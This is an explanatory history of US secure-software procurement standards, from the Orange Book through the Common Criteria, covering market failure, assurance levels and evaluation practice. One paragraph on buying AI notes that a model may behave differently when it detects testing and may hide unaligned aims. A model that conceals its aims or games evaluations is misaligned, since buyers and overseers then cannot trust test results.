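# Government procurement standards for secure software, from the Orange Book to the 2026 federal AI contract clause

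## Why a buyer who cannot see security writes a standard for it

Federal procurement standards for secure software require suppliers to give evidence of security before the US government will buy their products. The Defense Department published the first in 1983, a set of criteria for grading computer systems that soon became known as the Orange Book. Later standards include the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and FedRAMP, a programme that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. More recently, agencies have asked suppliers for signed statements about how they develop software and for software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program. Since 2024, the government has also been writing contract rules for AI models.

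The US government is the largest buyer of goods and services in the world, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). Yet like any other software buyer, it can see what a program does but not how well the program will stand up to an attack.

### The market for lemons

The usual explanation of why buyers underpay for hidden quality comes from the economist George Akerlof. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market in which good and bad cars sell at the same price because only the sellers know which are good.

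Secure software can disappear from a market when buyers cannot tell it from insecure software. Suppose buyers would pay up to $1,000 for a secure product and up to $400 for an insecure one. Vendors must earn $800 a copy to cover their costs on the secure product and $300 on the insecure one, and half the products on offer are secure. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell at a profit. Because they cannot, a sensible buyer will offer no more than the average value, $700. Vendors of the secure product lose $100 a copy at that price and drop out. Once buyers notice that only insecure products remain, the price falls to $400 or less.

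The secure product could survive if it already made up two thirds of the market, since the average value would then reach $800. Even then, any single vendor could save $500 a copy by skimping on security, and the market price would barely move. Akerlof argued that the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one who supplied it.

The result is worse in Akerlof's own model, where nobody buys at any price even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Car quality, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* of up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car on offer is then worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every car is on offer, but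 average quality is only 1, so the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used this argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. Hardware and software vendors had given similar testimony around 1990, in interviews with a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* records that vendors heard customers describe the security they would like, but never heard them refuse to buy a product without it. The first vendor to bring out a secure product could charge extra for a year or two before customers came to expect that security as standard.

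Even a buyer with perfect information would underpay for security, because some of the harm from insecure software falls on other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might spend $100 to protect their own machines, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

One objection to the lemons argument is that sellers may not know much about security either. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, argues that they are as ill-informed as buyers, which makes security a market for "silver bullets" instead. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. That seems to show ignorance among the users of security products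 more than among the makers. But Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), concede much of the point, writing that in many cases "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is". Requiring vendors to disclose what they know may be enough if they know which products are weak, but if they don't, someone has to find out first.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but according to Anderson and Moore, software vendors had avoided most such risk by 2006. Software has brands, but Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know are poor from big suppliers because a famous name protects their jobs when things go wrong. A very large customer can also write down what it wants and refuse to buy without evidence that the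 product meets those requirements.

### Features and assurance

A buyer's standard can cover security features and assurance. Security features are the mechanisms a product has, such as passwords, access controls and audit logs. Assurance is the grounds for confidence that those mechanisms do what the maker claims. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the difference with two painted picnic tables that look identical and seat the same number of people. One will last longer because it is made of pressure-treated lumber, but the paint hides this from the buyer.

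Features are fairly easy to specify and to see. Assurance is harder, because a complex system has too many possible states to test, and in 1991 formally proving that a whole system obeyed its security policy was beyond the state of the art. Evaluators therefore relied on indirect evidence, including development practices, documentation and the trustworthiness of the developers. The Council's committee illustrated the problem with two identical products, one from a team with top-secret clearances and extensive paperwork, the other from a team with neither. The second would probably get a much lower assurance rating, though it was no less secure.

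A related choice is whether to check the product or the process that made it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the federal standards agency NIST, treats both as legitimate things to check. Someone who checks a product reads the design or code of a particular version and tries to break it. The findings may no longer hold once the vendor ships the next version. Someone who checks a process asks how the company works, for example whether it separates the systems it builds software on from the rest of its network, or scans its code for known flaws before each release. This works better for software that changes every week, which is why NIST preferred it in *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022). But a company that follows good practices can still ship a bad release.

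### Four ways to get evidence

A buyer can send its own evaluators, rely on a private laboratory that the vendor pays, accept the supplier's signed statement, or ask the supplier to disclose what is in the product. It matters a good deal who pays and who suffers when the evidence is wrong. Anderson gives the example of cash machines. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew careless and had much more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

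When the buyer uses its own evaluators, the public pays their salaries, and the vendor pays the costs of preparing documents and waiting. The buyer suffers the consequences of an error, so it has a reason to examine products carefully. Anderson considered this the great virtue of the Orange Book, despite its faults. The drawback is that a government office has a limited number of people who can analyze an operating system in detail, and products age while they wait for evaluation.

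Private laboratories remove the queue by letting vendors pay for evaluation, as they do under the Common Criteria. The buyer still bears the loss if the laboratory misses something. Anderson argued that this arrangement led vendors to shop for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. Governments license the laboratories and can in theory withdraw the licence, but Anderson found the outcome unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. That is a small sample, and disputed cases are the most likely to have gone badly.

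Better data come from a similar market, the privacy seals that websites display. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, starts from the premise that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against the results of automated tests for spam, unwanted software and similar abuses. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. TRUSTe was paid only when it certified a site, and it relied largely on applicants' self-assessments.

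BBBOnLine also charged applicants for its rival seal, but examined them more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample failed, about 1%, although the difference from uncertified sites was too small to rule out chance. Charging the vendor therefore does not by itself make a certificate unreliable. But strictness also limited the programme, which had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed to new applicants. The tests came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised, and measured general misbehaviour, which is broader than the privacy practices the seals covered.

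A supplier's signed statement, or attestation, is the cheapest evidence. The supplier pays for whatever internal checking it chooses to do before signing. If the statement is false, the buyer bears the loss unless it can recover the money, for instance under the False Claims Act, which makes suppliers liable for knowingly false claims for government payment. The buyer still bears the loss from an honest mistake. NIST's 2022 guidance recommended that agencies accept self-attestation unless the risk called for more. The Defense Department had already found self-attestation unreliable and begun a programme of independent checks, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022).

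With disclosure, the supplier vouches only for the accuracy of the information it hands over. The supplier pays to compile that information, while the buyer pays to interpret it and bears the risk of misreading it. The buyer's costs can be large. NIST advised agencies against routinely asking for detailed records such as source code and scan results, partly because analysing them takes considerable expertise. Such records also contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers, which the agency would then have to protect.

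In *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) advise agencies choosing a method of assessment to weigh the likelihood and severity of a failure against the cost of proof to everyone involved, including suppliers and the agency itself. They call this balance the "confidence point" and say that it has to be estimated, as no formula yields it. Under White House Circular A-119, agencies should also consider private checking schemes before they build their own.

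### From statute to contract clause

A federal requirement usually passes through several documents before it reaches a supplier. Congress may pass a statute. The president may sign an executive order, which directs agencies rather than suppliers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and management, then issues a memorandum telling agencies what to do. The requirement generally reaches suppliers through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which prescribes clauses for agencies to put in their contracts. Carpenter, Trout and Fiorentino (2024), in *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*, explain that the contract, rather than the FAR itself, binds the contractor, although courts sometimes read a required term into a contract that lacks it.

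Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, laid out most of this sequence in advance. It directed NIST to write guidance on secure software development and OMB to make agencies comply with it. It also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to recommend contract language to the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation. Each step depended on a different office and could stall there.

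An agency may depart from the FAR for a whole category of purchases by adopting a class deviation. Amending the FAR ordinarily involves public notice and comment, but a deviation can take effect by memorandum. In April 2025, Executive Order 14275 set the policy that the FAR should contain only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The FAR Council wrote model text, and agencies adopted it through deviations. At the Department of Homeland Security, *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-04) for FAR Part 1* (Courtney) covered a single part of the regulation. At the Commerce Department, *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53* (Bradley, 2025) covered all of it. An agency can drop a security requirement this way as quickly as it can add one, and requirements with no statute behind them are the most vulnerable to removal.

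### Judging the results

Four measures make it possible to compare schemes as different as a laboratory evaluation and a signed form. The first is how much expense and delay the scheme imposed on suppliers and agencies. The second is uptake, meaning how many suppliers complied and whether agencies bought from them. The third is whether other customers also got more secure products or the government merely got a special version. The fourth is the effect on actual security, which is by far the hardest to establish.

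The number of flaws that evaluators remove is weak evidence about the risk that remains, as a calculation by Anderson shows. In the example, a large product has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Comparing how certified and uncertified products fared in use, as Edelman did for websites, would give better evidence, but it requires failure data that vendors and agencies seldom publish.

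The record matters for AI because alignment is also hard for a buyer to see. An aligned model pursues the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching, but in a demonstration an unaligned model may look the same. An agency buying under the General Services Administration's 2026 AI clause can list the features it wants, but it also needs assurance that the model is aligned. The objection that sellers may be ignorant too is stronger for AI than it was for software, because developers cannot simply read a model's aims from its internal numbers. Even a sincere signed statement can reflect only what their tests found. Tests are also less dependable for AI, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

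## The Orange Book, 1983 to 1999

The Orange Book grew out of a problem the military faced in the 1960s, which was how to protect classified data on a shared computer. Before then, an agency could lock a machine in a vault and run one job at a time. Time-sharing systems let many people work at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data in the same memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted to handle both on a mainframe that people without security clearances also used.

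A Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded in 1970 that the technology of the day could not do this safely. Lipner points out in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the Ware Report meant, in effect, that commands like this one could not have the systems they required. The Air Force then asked a second panel, led by the consultant James P. Anderson, to find a solution.

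The Anderson Report of October 1972 estimated that the lack of secure systems cost $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. Teams hired to break into existing systems had succeeded every time. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that "repaired" systems were easier to break into the next time, because the patches usually introduced new flaws.

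### From commissioning systems to evaluating them

The Anderson panel assumed that the government would pay for research, write a specification and buy from whichever contractor met it. Lipner finds the panel surprisingly silent about the commercial computer industry, for which the government was one customer among many.

The government-built systems went badly. Funding for a secure version of Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs, collapsed in 1976, largely because some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. That year the Defense Department awarded a contract for Autodin II, a secure military network. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the request for proposals did not adequately define its security terms, and that the project involved a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". The department cancelled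 the network in 1982, when it was two and a half years behind schedule. Even systems that worked became a burden because manufacturers discontinued the hardware and the people who understood the software moved to other projects.

In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy. The department would publish criteria, vendors would build products to meet them as part of their normal business, and a government centre would evaluate the products. Lipner could not establish exactly why Walker changed his mind, but vendors disliked the new strategy less than being ordered to build to government specifications.

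Walker wanted to put the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST. He told Admiral Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in August 1980. Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president to stop it. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that the scene was partly staged, because Inman had already agreed on a compromise with Walker's superior. The centre would belong to the NSA but stay separate from its secretive code-making branch. It opened in 1981 and became the National Computer Security Center in 1985.

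### Controlling who sees what

The criteria took their central idea, the reference monitor, from the Anderson Report. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against the rules on who may have it. No program can be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Designers tried to put the reference monitor in a security kernel, a small core of the operating system. If the kernel worked, a mistake or a hostile programmer elsewhere in the system could not expose classified data. The Air Force paid for a demonstration kernel with only about 1,000 instructions.

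A reference monitor can enforce discretionary or mandatory rules. With discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. With mandatory access control, the system compares a label on the file, such as "Secret", with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result.

Mandatory control matters because of Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something else. Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance runs a text editor that also copies secret files into an unclassified one. Discretionary control does not stop the copying, because the editor runs with the officer's own permissions. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research contractor MITRE, developed a mathematical model that prevents it. Under their model, a program cannot read data above its clearance ("no read up") or write to a file with a lower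 label than the data it is reading ("no write down"). The editor can still read the secret file, but it cannot copy the contents into an unclassified one.

Real computers needed exceptions to the rule. The program that manages a shared printer, for example, has to read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the print queue, so designers had to exempt it and trust it. Computers also leak information through covert channels, which the model does not cover. For example, most systems block a program from changing a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse with top-secret access can therefore signal to an uncleared user by reading or not reading a shared file. Each time the user tries to change the file, success or failure reveals one bit.

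Engineers could slow covert channels but not remove them all. The working limit became one bit per second, which is fast enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes. In a statement for Neumann's *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024), Schaefer, who says he and a colleague never agreed with the limit, attributes it to Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director. Schaefer also says covert channels were one reason researchers stopped calling such systems "secure" and began calling them "trusted".

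### Seven classes

The centre published the criteria in August 1983, and the Defense Department made them an official standard in December 1985. The criteria sorted systems into seven classes, and each class included the requirements of the classes below it. The table condenses the official summary in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991).

| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D, Minimal Protection | Nothing: for systems that failed to reach a higher class |
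| C1, Discretionary Security Protection | Separation of users from one another's data, with discretionary access control |
| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Individual accountability through logins and audit logs, and finer control over access |
| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Labels on data, mandatory access control and an informal statement of the security policy |
| B2, Structured Protection | Mandatory control over everything in the system, a formal policy model and a search for covert channels |
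| B3, Security Domains | A full reference monitor, with all inessential code kept out of it |
| A1, Verified Design | No new features, but a formal specification of the design and mathematical verification of it |

Each class therefore required both a set of security features and a level of assurance that they worked. A vendor could not get credit for strong evidence about a product with simple controls, or for extensive controls backed by weak evidence. One of MITRE's researchers had proposed letting each developer choose the requirements that suited the application. Schell objected that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical ideas. He argued that they needed ranked classes and a list of the products in each, and Schaefer says that this argument decided the question.

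Even A1 required proof only about the design, not the program that customers would run. Early drafts included a class A2, which required proof of the source code as well, but the centre dropped it as beyond the state of the art. On one early project, specialists verified two to six lines of code a day, and the United States had perhaps 200 people who could do the work. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would take one person roughly 7 to 20 years.

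Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built one of the leading theorem-proving programs, called it "nonsense" to trust a program because someone had proved something about its design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI disagreed. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that a vendor would be several versions ahead by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, and that proving the code was pointless if the design was wrong. He thought the purpose of attempting a proof was to find flaws, and that design flaws were the most valuable to find.

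The centre's staff described B1 as mandatory access control with "training wheels". They expected companies to earn a C2 rating for their existing products, add labels to reach B1, and then start the real work at B2 and above.

### An evaluation, step by step

The centre evaluated products free of charge. A vendor began by signing an agreement with the centre and assigning staff to the evaluation. The vendor supplied a user guide to the security features, an administrator's manual, records of its own tests and a description of the design. A team of government and contractor staff, including some from MITRE, then checked the product against each requirement of the class the vendor wanted.

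The team often could not tell how a requirement applied to an unusual product and asked for an official interpretation. Someone drafted a proposal, others reviewed it, and the centre revised it, reviewed it again and published it. Schaefer says this took anywhere from weeks to years. Meanwhile, the vendor had to decide how to build the product without knowing the answer, because evaluators could not give advice that the centre might later contradict. The centre treated interpretations as case law, and they nearly always added requirements, which staff called "criteria creep".

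If the product passed, the centre issued a final report and put it on the Evaluated Products List. Vendors could cite the list in advertisements, and procurement officers could cite it in specifications. The rating applied only to the version the team had examined, which was usually several releases old by then. The centre later created a Ratings Maintenance Program so that vendors of products in the lower classes could carry a rating over to new versions, but during Schaefer's time there the staff never agreed on how to do this at B2 or above.

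By 1990 the centre was finishing about five evaluations a year, according to the National Academies, and one member of staff told the Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." The centre had trouble hiring people who had built complex systems, since most of them preferred building systems to evaluating them. It therefore relied on recent graduates, and vendors complained that the evaluators knew less than the engineers whose work they were judging.

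The database company Sybase began work on a class B1 database in 1985 and released it in February 1990, before the centre had finished writing its criteria for databases. The Air Force adopted it anyway, for a system that tracked military airlifts worldwide. Because of the delay, the Academies expected the database to be in use for a full year before the centre gave any opinion on its security.

### Arguments over the wording

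The vendors' security staff had talked with the government's experts for years, and several had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, so they thought they knew what it meant. The 1982 draft named real products as examples for most classes, but the centre removed the examples before publication.

One of those examples was RACF, an IBM add-on that controlled access to files on its mainframes. The draft listed it under C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1, a grade no other product ever received. The two insiders remember the reason differently. Lipner recalls that RACF let new files contain data left over from deleted ones, and that IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the machine too much. ACF2, a competing product, prevented this and earned a C2 at about the same time. Schaefer, who presented IBM with its certificate, says RACF missed C2 because customers could turn off the audit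 log to improve performance. In both accounts, IBM put its customers' wish for speed above a requirement that the text stated fairly clearly.

Other requirements were unclear. Class C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. The writers had worked together for so long that the phrase seemed obvious to them, but the evaluators had only the text and could not tell whether it covered the channels through which running programs pass messages to each other. If it did, a vendor had to add permission checks and logging to all of them. The text also left unclear whether a system could contain some objects with no controls on them, and how far login and logging rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up a tape.

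Evaluators and vendors argued about such things on an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A former employee of one vendor told Lipner that evaluators made the company build an extra tool for a product that controlled access in an unusual way. The tool reported each user's access rights in a form the evaluators could follow. The employee thought evaluators made up an interpretation when they met a design they did not expect.

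The dispute over documents made the most work for vendors with the least benefit. At C2 and B1, the Orange Book required only a modest description of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents even for these classes, because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. This was reasonable, but commercial developers often had no such documents or had let them go out of date. Vendors hired staff and contractors to write the documents after the fact. The developers did not use these documents, so they did not improve the product.

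Schaefer largely blames the people who wrote the Orange Book, himself included. When evaluators asked what a term meant, the writers often disagreed. They had treated the glossary as an afterthought and had never asked a contract lawyer or an experienced procurement officer to review the wording. They also had not said which requirements mattered most. One early prototype intended for an A1 rating was a secure version of an IBM operating system. It had the architecture and the proofs, but would have received a D because it could not tell apart several people using the same virtual machine.

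### Why high assurance found few buyers

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

The centre completed between two and four evaluations a year until 1991, then 6 in 1992, 5 in 1993, 17 in 1994, 11 in 1995, 4 in 1996, 6 in 1997 and 3 in 1998. Some products were evaluated several times, so the number of products is smaller. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, the classes the whole scheme was designed for, and some of those 15 were repeat evaluations of the same few systems.

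The security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation built for its VAX computers shows why. Digital conceived the project in 1981, judged it feasible in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984. The company aimed for an A1 rating. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the kernel divided one machine into several virtual machines, which could run Digital's ordinary operating systems and their applications. Customers would not have to give up familiar software to get the security.

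The work was slow and unusually strict. Digital kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network, so nobody could plant a flaw in the kernel. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, about fifty times the size of the Air Force's demonstration kernel. The team never completed the kernel's formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Outside customers began full trials in late 1989. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the trials went very well and the team was confident of an A1 rating.

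Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that it would not have sold enough to make a profit. The VAX model it ran on was near the end of its life, and was slower and more expensive than newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Most buyers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations in the nine years since the project began. The State Department also restricted exports of operating systems at B3 and A1 so tightly that Digital expected fewer sales even to close NATO allies. The company had plans to fix the technical shortcomings, but was not convinced that sales would ever cover the cost. Some members of the team thought there were enough customers.

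Honeywell's experience selling an A1 system suggests that Digital was right to be pessimistic. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to earn the rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. The company settled for B3 and stopped doing formal proofs.

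MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building and evaluating a high-assurance product took so long that it was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Buyers chose something newer and cheaper, so each vendor had to spread its costs over fewer sales and charge more. Agencies contributed by setting strict security requirements in their requests for proposals and then waiving those requirements.

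The procurement rules also worked against the higher classes. Multics earned a B2 rating in 1985, and the Air Force tried to require B2 for a purchase. A procurement officer refused because only one product qualified, which made the requirement anticompetitive. But the first vendor to reach a higher class would always be alone there for a while, just when it most needed a customer. Schaefer also saw contracts that required too high a class. Many required A1 for systems whose users were all cleared for nearly everything on the machine, where B1 would have been enough. At least one required A2, a class that did not exist.

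Cost and delay might have mattered less if people had liked using the products. The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment applied the Bell–LaPadula model to email, and Lipner reports that the resulting system was almost unusable, and hard to use securely. For example, an officer who receives a secret message and wants to send an unclassified reply, perhaps just "yes", has to go through a series of extra steps to declassify it, because the system cannot distinguish the reply from a Trojan horse copying secret data into an unclassified file. Designers could relax the model's restrictions by trusting the mail program, but that increased the amount of code that could leak secrets, which weakened the reason for having the model.

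Even within the centre, Schaefer could not persuade the director or most office chiefs to use any product on the list, including the Multics system that the centre had bought for its evaluators.

Commercial buyers had even less reason to pay. Banks worried more about someone altering a record than about someone reading it, and companies do not sort their staff by security clearance. Lipner published a paper in 1982 on how businesses might use mandatory controls, but in a statement for Neumann's report he doubts that anyone ever used it. He adds that these systems were originally meant to save the government from giving each user several computers, a saving that mattered less as prices for computers and networks fell.

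Potential buyers of an A1 system had the best evidence of quality that anyone knew how to produce, and they still did not want the system at its price. This market failure differs somewhat from the one in Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. A certificate can solve that problem, but only for customers who value the quality it certifies.

### C2 by '92

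By the late 1980s the centre had few rated products and almost none in the higher classes, so it focused on the lower ones. On 15 July 1987 a government committee on information security directed federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992. The rule, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", covered multi-user computers that held classified or sensitive information.

Agencies applied the Orange Book inconsistently. The National Academies looked at 30 requests for proposals from 1989, 10 from the Defense Department and 20 from civilian agencies. Five had no security requirements. Thirteen required suppliers to follow government security standards, though three of the Defense Department's did not specify an Orange Book class. Only six included audit features. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from one purchase of personal computers because no available product met it.

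The policy nevertheless achieved its goal, because C2 required so little. A vendor could meet it with passwords, file permissions and an audit log, without redesigning the system or making it harder to use. Most large vendors therefore had their standard operating system evaluated rather than building a special version for the government. Lipner argues that the policy then enforced itself, because it was hard to buy a commercial operating system without the rating, and an agency could ignore the directive and still end up with a C2 system. The Evaluated Products List filled up late, however, with 46 of the 76 evaluations coming after 1992.

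The most important example is Microsoft's Windows NT, from which today's versions of Windows descend. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, credits the policy as one reason Microsoft gave NT stronger security than its earlier systems. But as of the summer of 1996, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled. Few customers can have used it that way. They received the features that C2 required, but the evaluation gave them little assurance about the systems they actually ran.

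### Was it worth it?

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. It set a precedent for government evaluation of commercial products, made vendors more aware of security, and eventually led to international cooperation. But it also sent researchers and vendors down what he calls "blind alleys": mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and discretionary features that customers never used. The government was not a big enough customer to change how vendors built their products, and even its own agencies did not value the changes it asked for.

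Schaefer defends the design of the Orange Book more than its results. He still prefers seven fixed classes to a menu and believes that vendors would not have tried to build trusted systems without a published standard. But he agrees that slow and unpredictable evaluations drove vendors away.

A participant who replied to Faigin makes a stronger case, conceding that the scheme was "essentially a failure" if judged by useful evaluated products, but arguing that it succeeded in spreading knowledge previously confined to a small circle of government researchers. According to this commenter, evaluation teams brought that knowledge into the companies, and engineers took it with them when they changed jobs, in a "security diaspora" that improved products across the industry. Another reply stresses that the NSA had never before discussed security so openly with vendors in general.

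Lipner gives a concrete example that supports the commenter's view. In his statement for Neumann, he calls the VAX kernel's strict division into layers, each depending only on those below it, its biggest contribution. He later worked at Microsoft, which reorganized Windows in the same way in the late 2000s, and he thinks he probably pointed the Windows team in that direction. The new structure made later versions much easier to build and test. The example is weak evidence because it rests on one engineer's recollection of an influence some twenty years after the VAX work.

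Discretionary controls, logins and audit logs are now everywhere, but vendors might have added them without government requirements. RACF and ACF2 were already on sale before 1983 because companies with many users on one mainframe wanted them. Lipner leaves open the question of what vendors would have done anyway. The government probably sped up the spread of these features, particularly to operating systems such as NT, rather than causing it.

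There is little evidence that any of this made computers harder to attack. After the Internet Worm, a self-replicating program, spread across the network in 1988, the security researcher Steven Bellovin reread the Orange Book and found nothing in it that would have stopped the worm. A senior colleague replied that B3 would have, because it required a thorough search for bugs, but Bellovin did not believe that any search could be that thorough. In another of the statements that Neumann collected, he also argues that most security problems in recent years have been in applications, whereas the Orange Book's model rested on the assumption that a trustworthy kernel could keep untrustworthy applications in check.

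By the 1990s the scheme was also losing influence abroad. The centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay twice to prepare for evaluation. European governments, Britain's in particular, objected that the Orange Book tied features to assurance. They wanted to certify simple devices to a very high standard, which it did not allow. The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in 1999, let buyers and vendors combine features and assurance much more freely. Schaefer considers this a step backwards, because even sophisticated customers would struggle to compare many slightly different certificates.

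## The Common Criteria, 1999 to today

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor states which security features its product has and separately chooses how much evidence to provide that those features work. The vendor pays a private laboratory for the evaluation, which had been free under the Orange Book.

In 1997 the NSA and NIST set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to run the American part of the scheme and review the laboratories' work. By 2006 the NSA was doing all the reviewing.

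### Targets, profiles and levels

Every evaluation starts from a security target, which the vendor writes or pays someone to write. It defines the product, lists the security features the vendor claims, and describes the conditions in which the vendor expects customers to use it. The vendor also decides which parts of the product to include. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong, explains that the laboratory examines exactly what is in the target, however much else the product does.

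A protection profile is a published set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or operating systems. An agency can write a profile describing what it needs, and vendors can then claim in their security targets that their products meet it. Under the original American rules, a vendor could also skip the profile and ask the laboratory to judge the product against the vendor's own claims.

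The amount of evidence depends on which of seven evaluation assurance levels the vendor picks. The table condenses the summary in *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

| Level | What evaluators test | What the level involves |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionality | Independent tests and a check of the user guidance, for uses where threats are not serious |
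| EAL2 | Structure | Low to moderate assurance |
| EAL3 | Methodology | Independent checks on some of the vendor's test results, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious weaknesses |
| EAL4 | Methodology and design | An independent search for obvious weaknesses, for ordinary commercial products |
| EAL5 | Semiformal design | Rigorous development, and resistance to moderately capable attackers |
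| EAL6 | Semiformal verified design | Resistance to highly capable attackers, for high-risk uses |
| EAL7 | Formal design | Independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results, for extremely high-risk uses |

A high assurance level means that evaluators gathered a lot of evidence about the vendor's claims, but those claims may be of little use to the buyer. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs a program that always paints the screen black. A program that reliably paints it red could still earn EAL4.

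A Common Criteria certificate is valid in many countries. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to accept one another's certificates up to EAL4, so vendors no longer had to pay for a separate evaluation on each side of the Atlantic. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members. Nine issued certificates and the rest only accepted them. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counts 31 members, 17 of them issuers.

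Before a product could get an American certificate above EAL4, the NSA itself had to test whatever went beyond that level. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list post, Shapiro (2002) complained that the NSA had seen no need to publish guidance for these evaluations because nobody was requesting one. High-assurance products had sold just as poorly under the Orange Book.

### From application to certificate

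A vendor first chooses an accredited laboratory, of which there were ten in 2006, and negotiates a price. The vendor then prepares its documents, the kind of paperwork that Orange Book vendors had complained about. According to the laboratories, this preparation took about six months on average.

Evaluators set up the product by following the vendor's instructions, because the certificate applies only to the configuration those instructions produce. They check the design documents, test the security features and look for weaknesses. Patel, who tested network and server products between 2019 and 2021, describes much of the work as trying things the product should refuse, such as a wrong password or an oversized packet.

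A correct refusal is harder to document than a success. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows only that the connection closed, so the evidence that the device refused for the right reason comes partly from the evaluator's notes.

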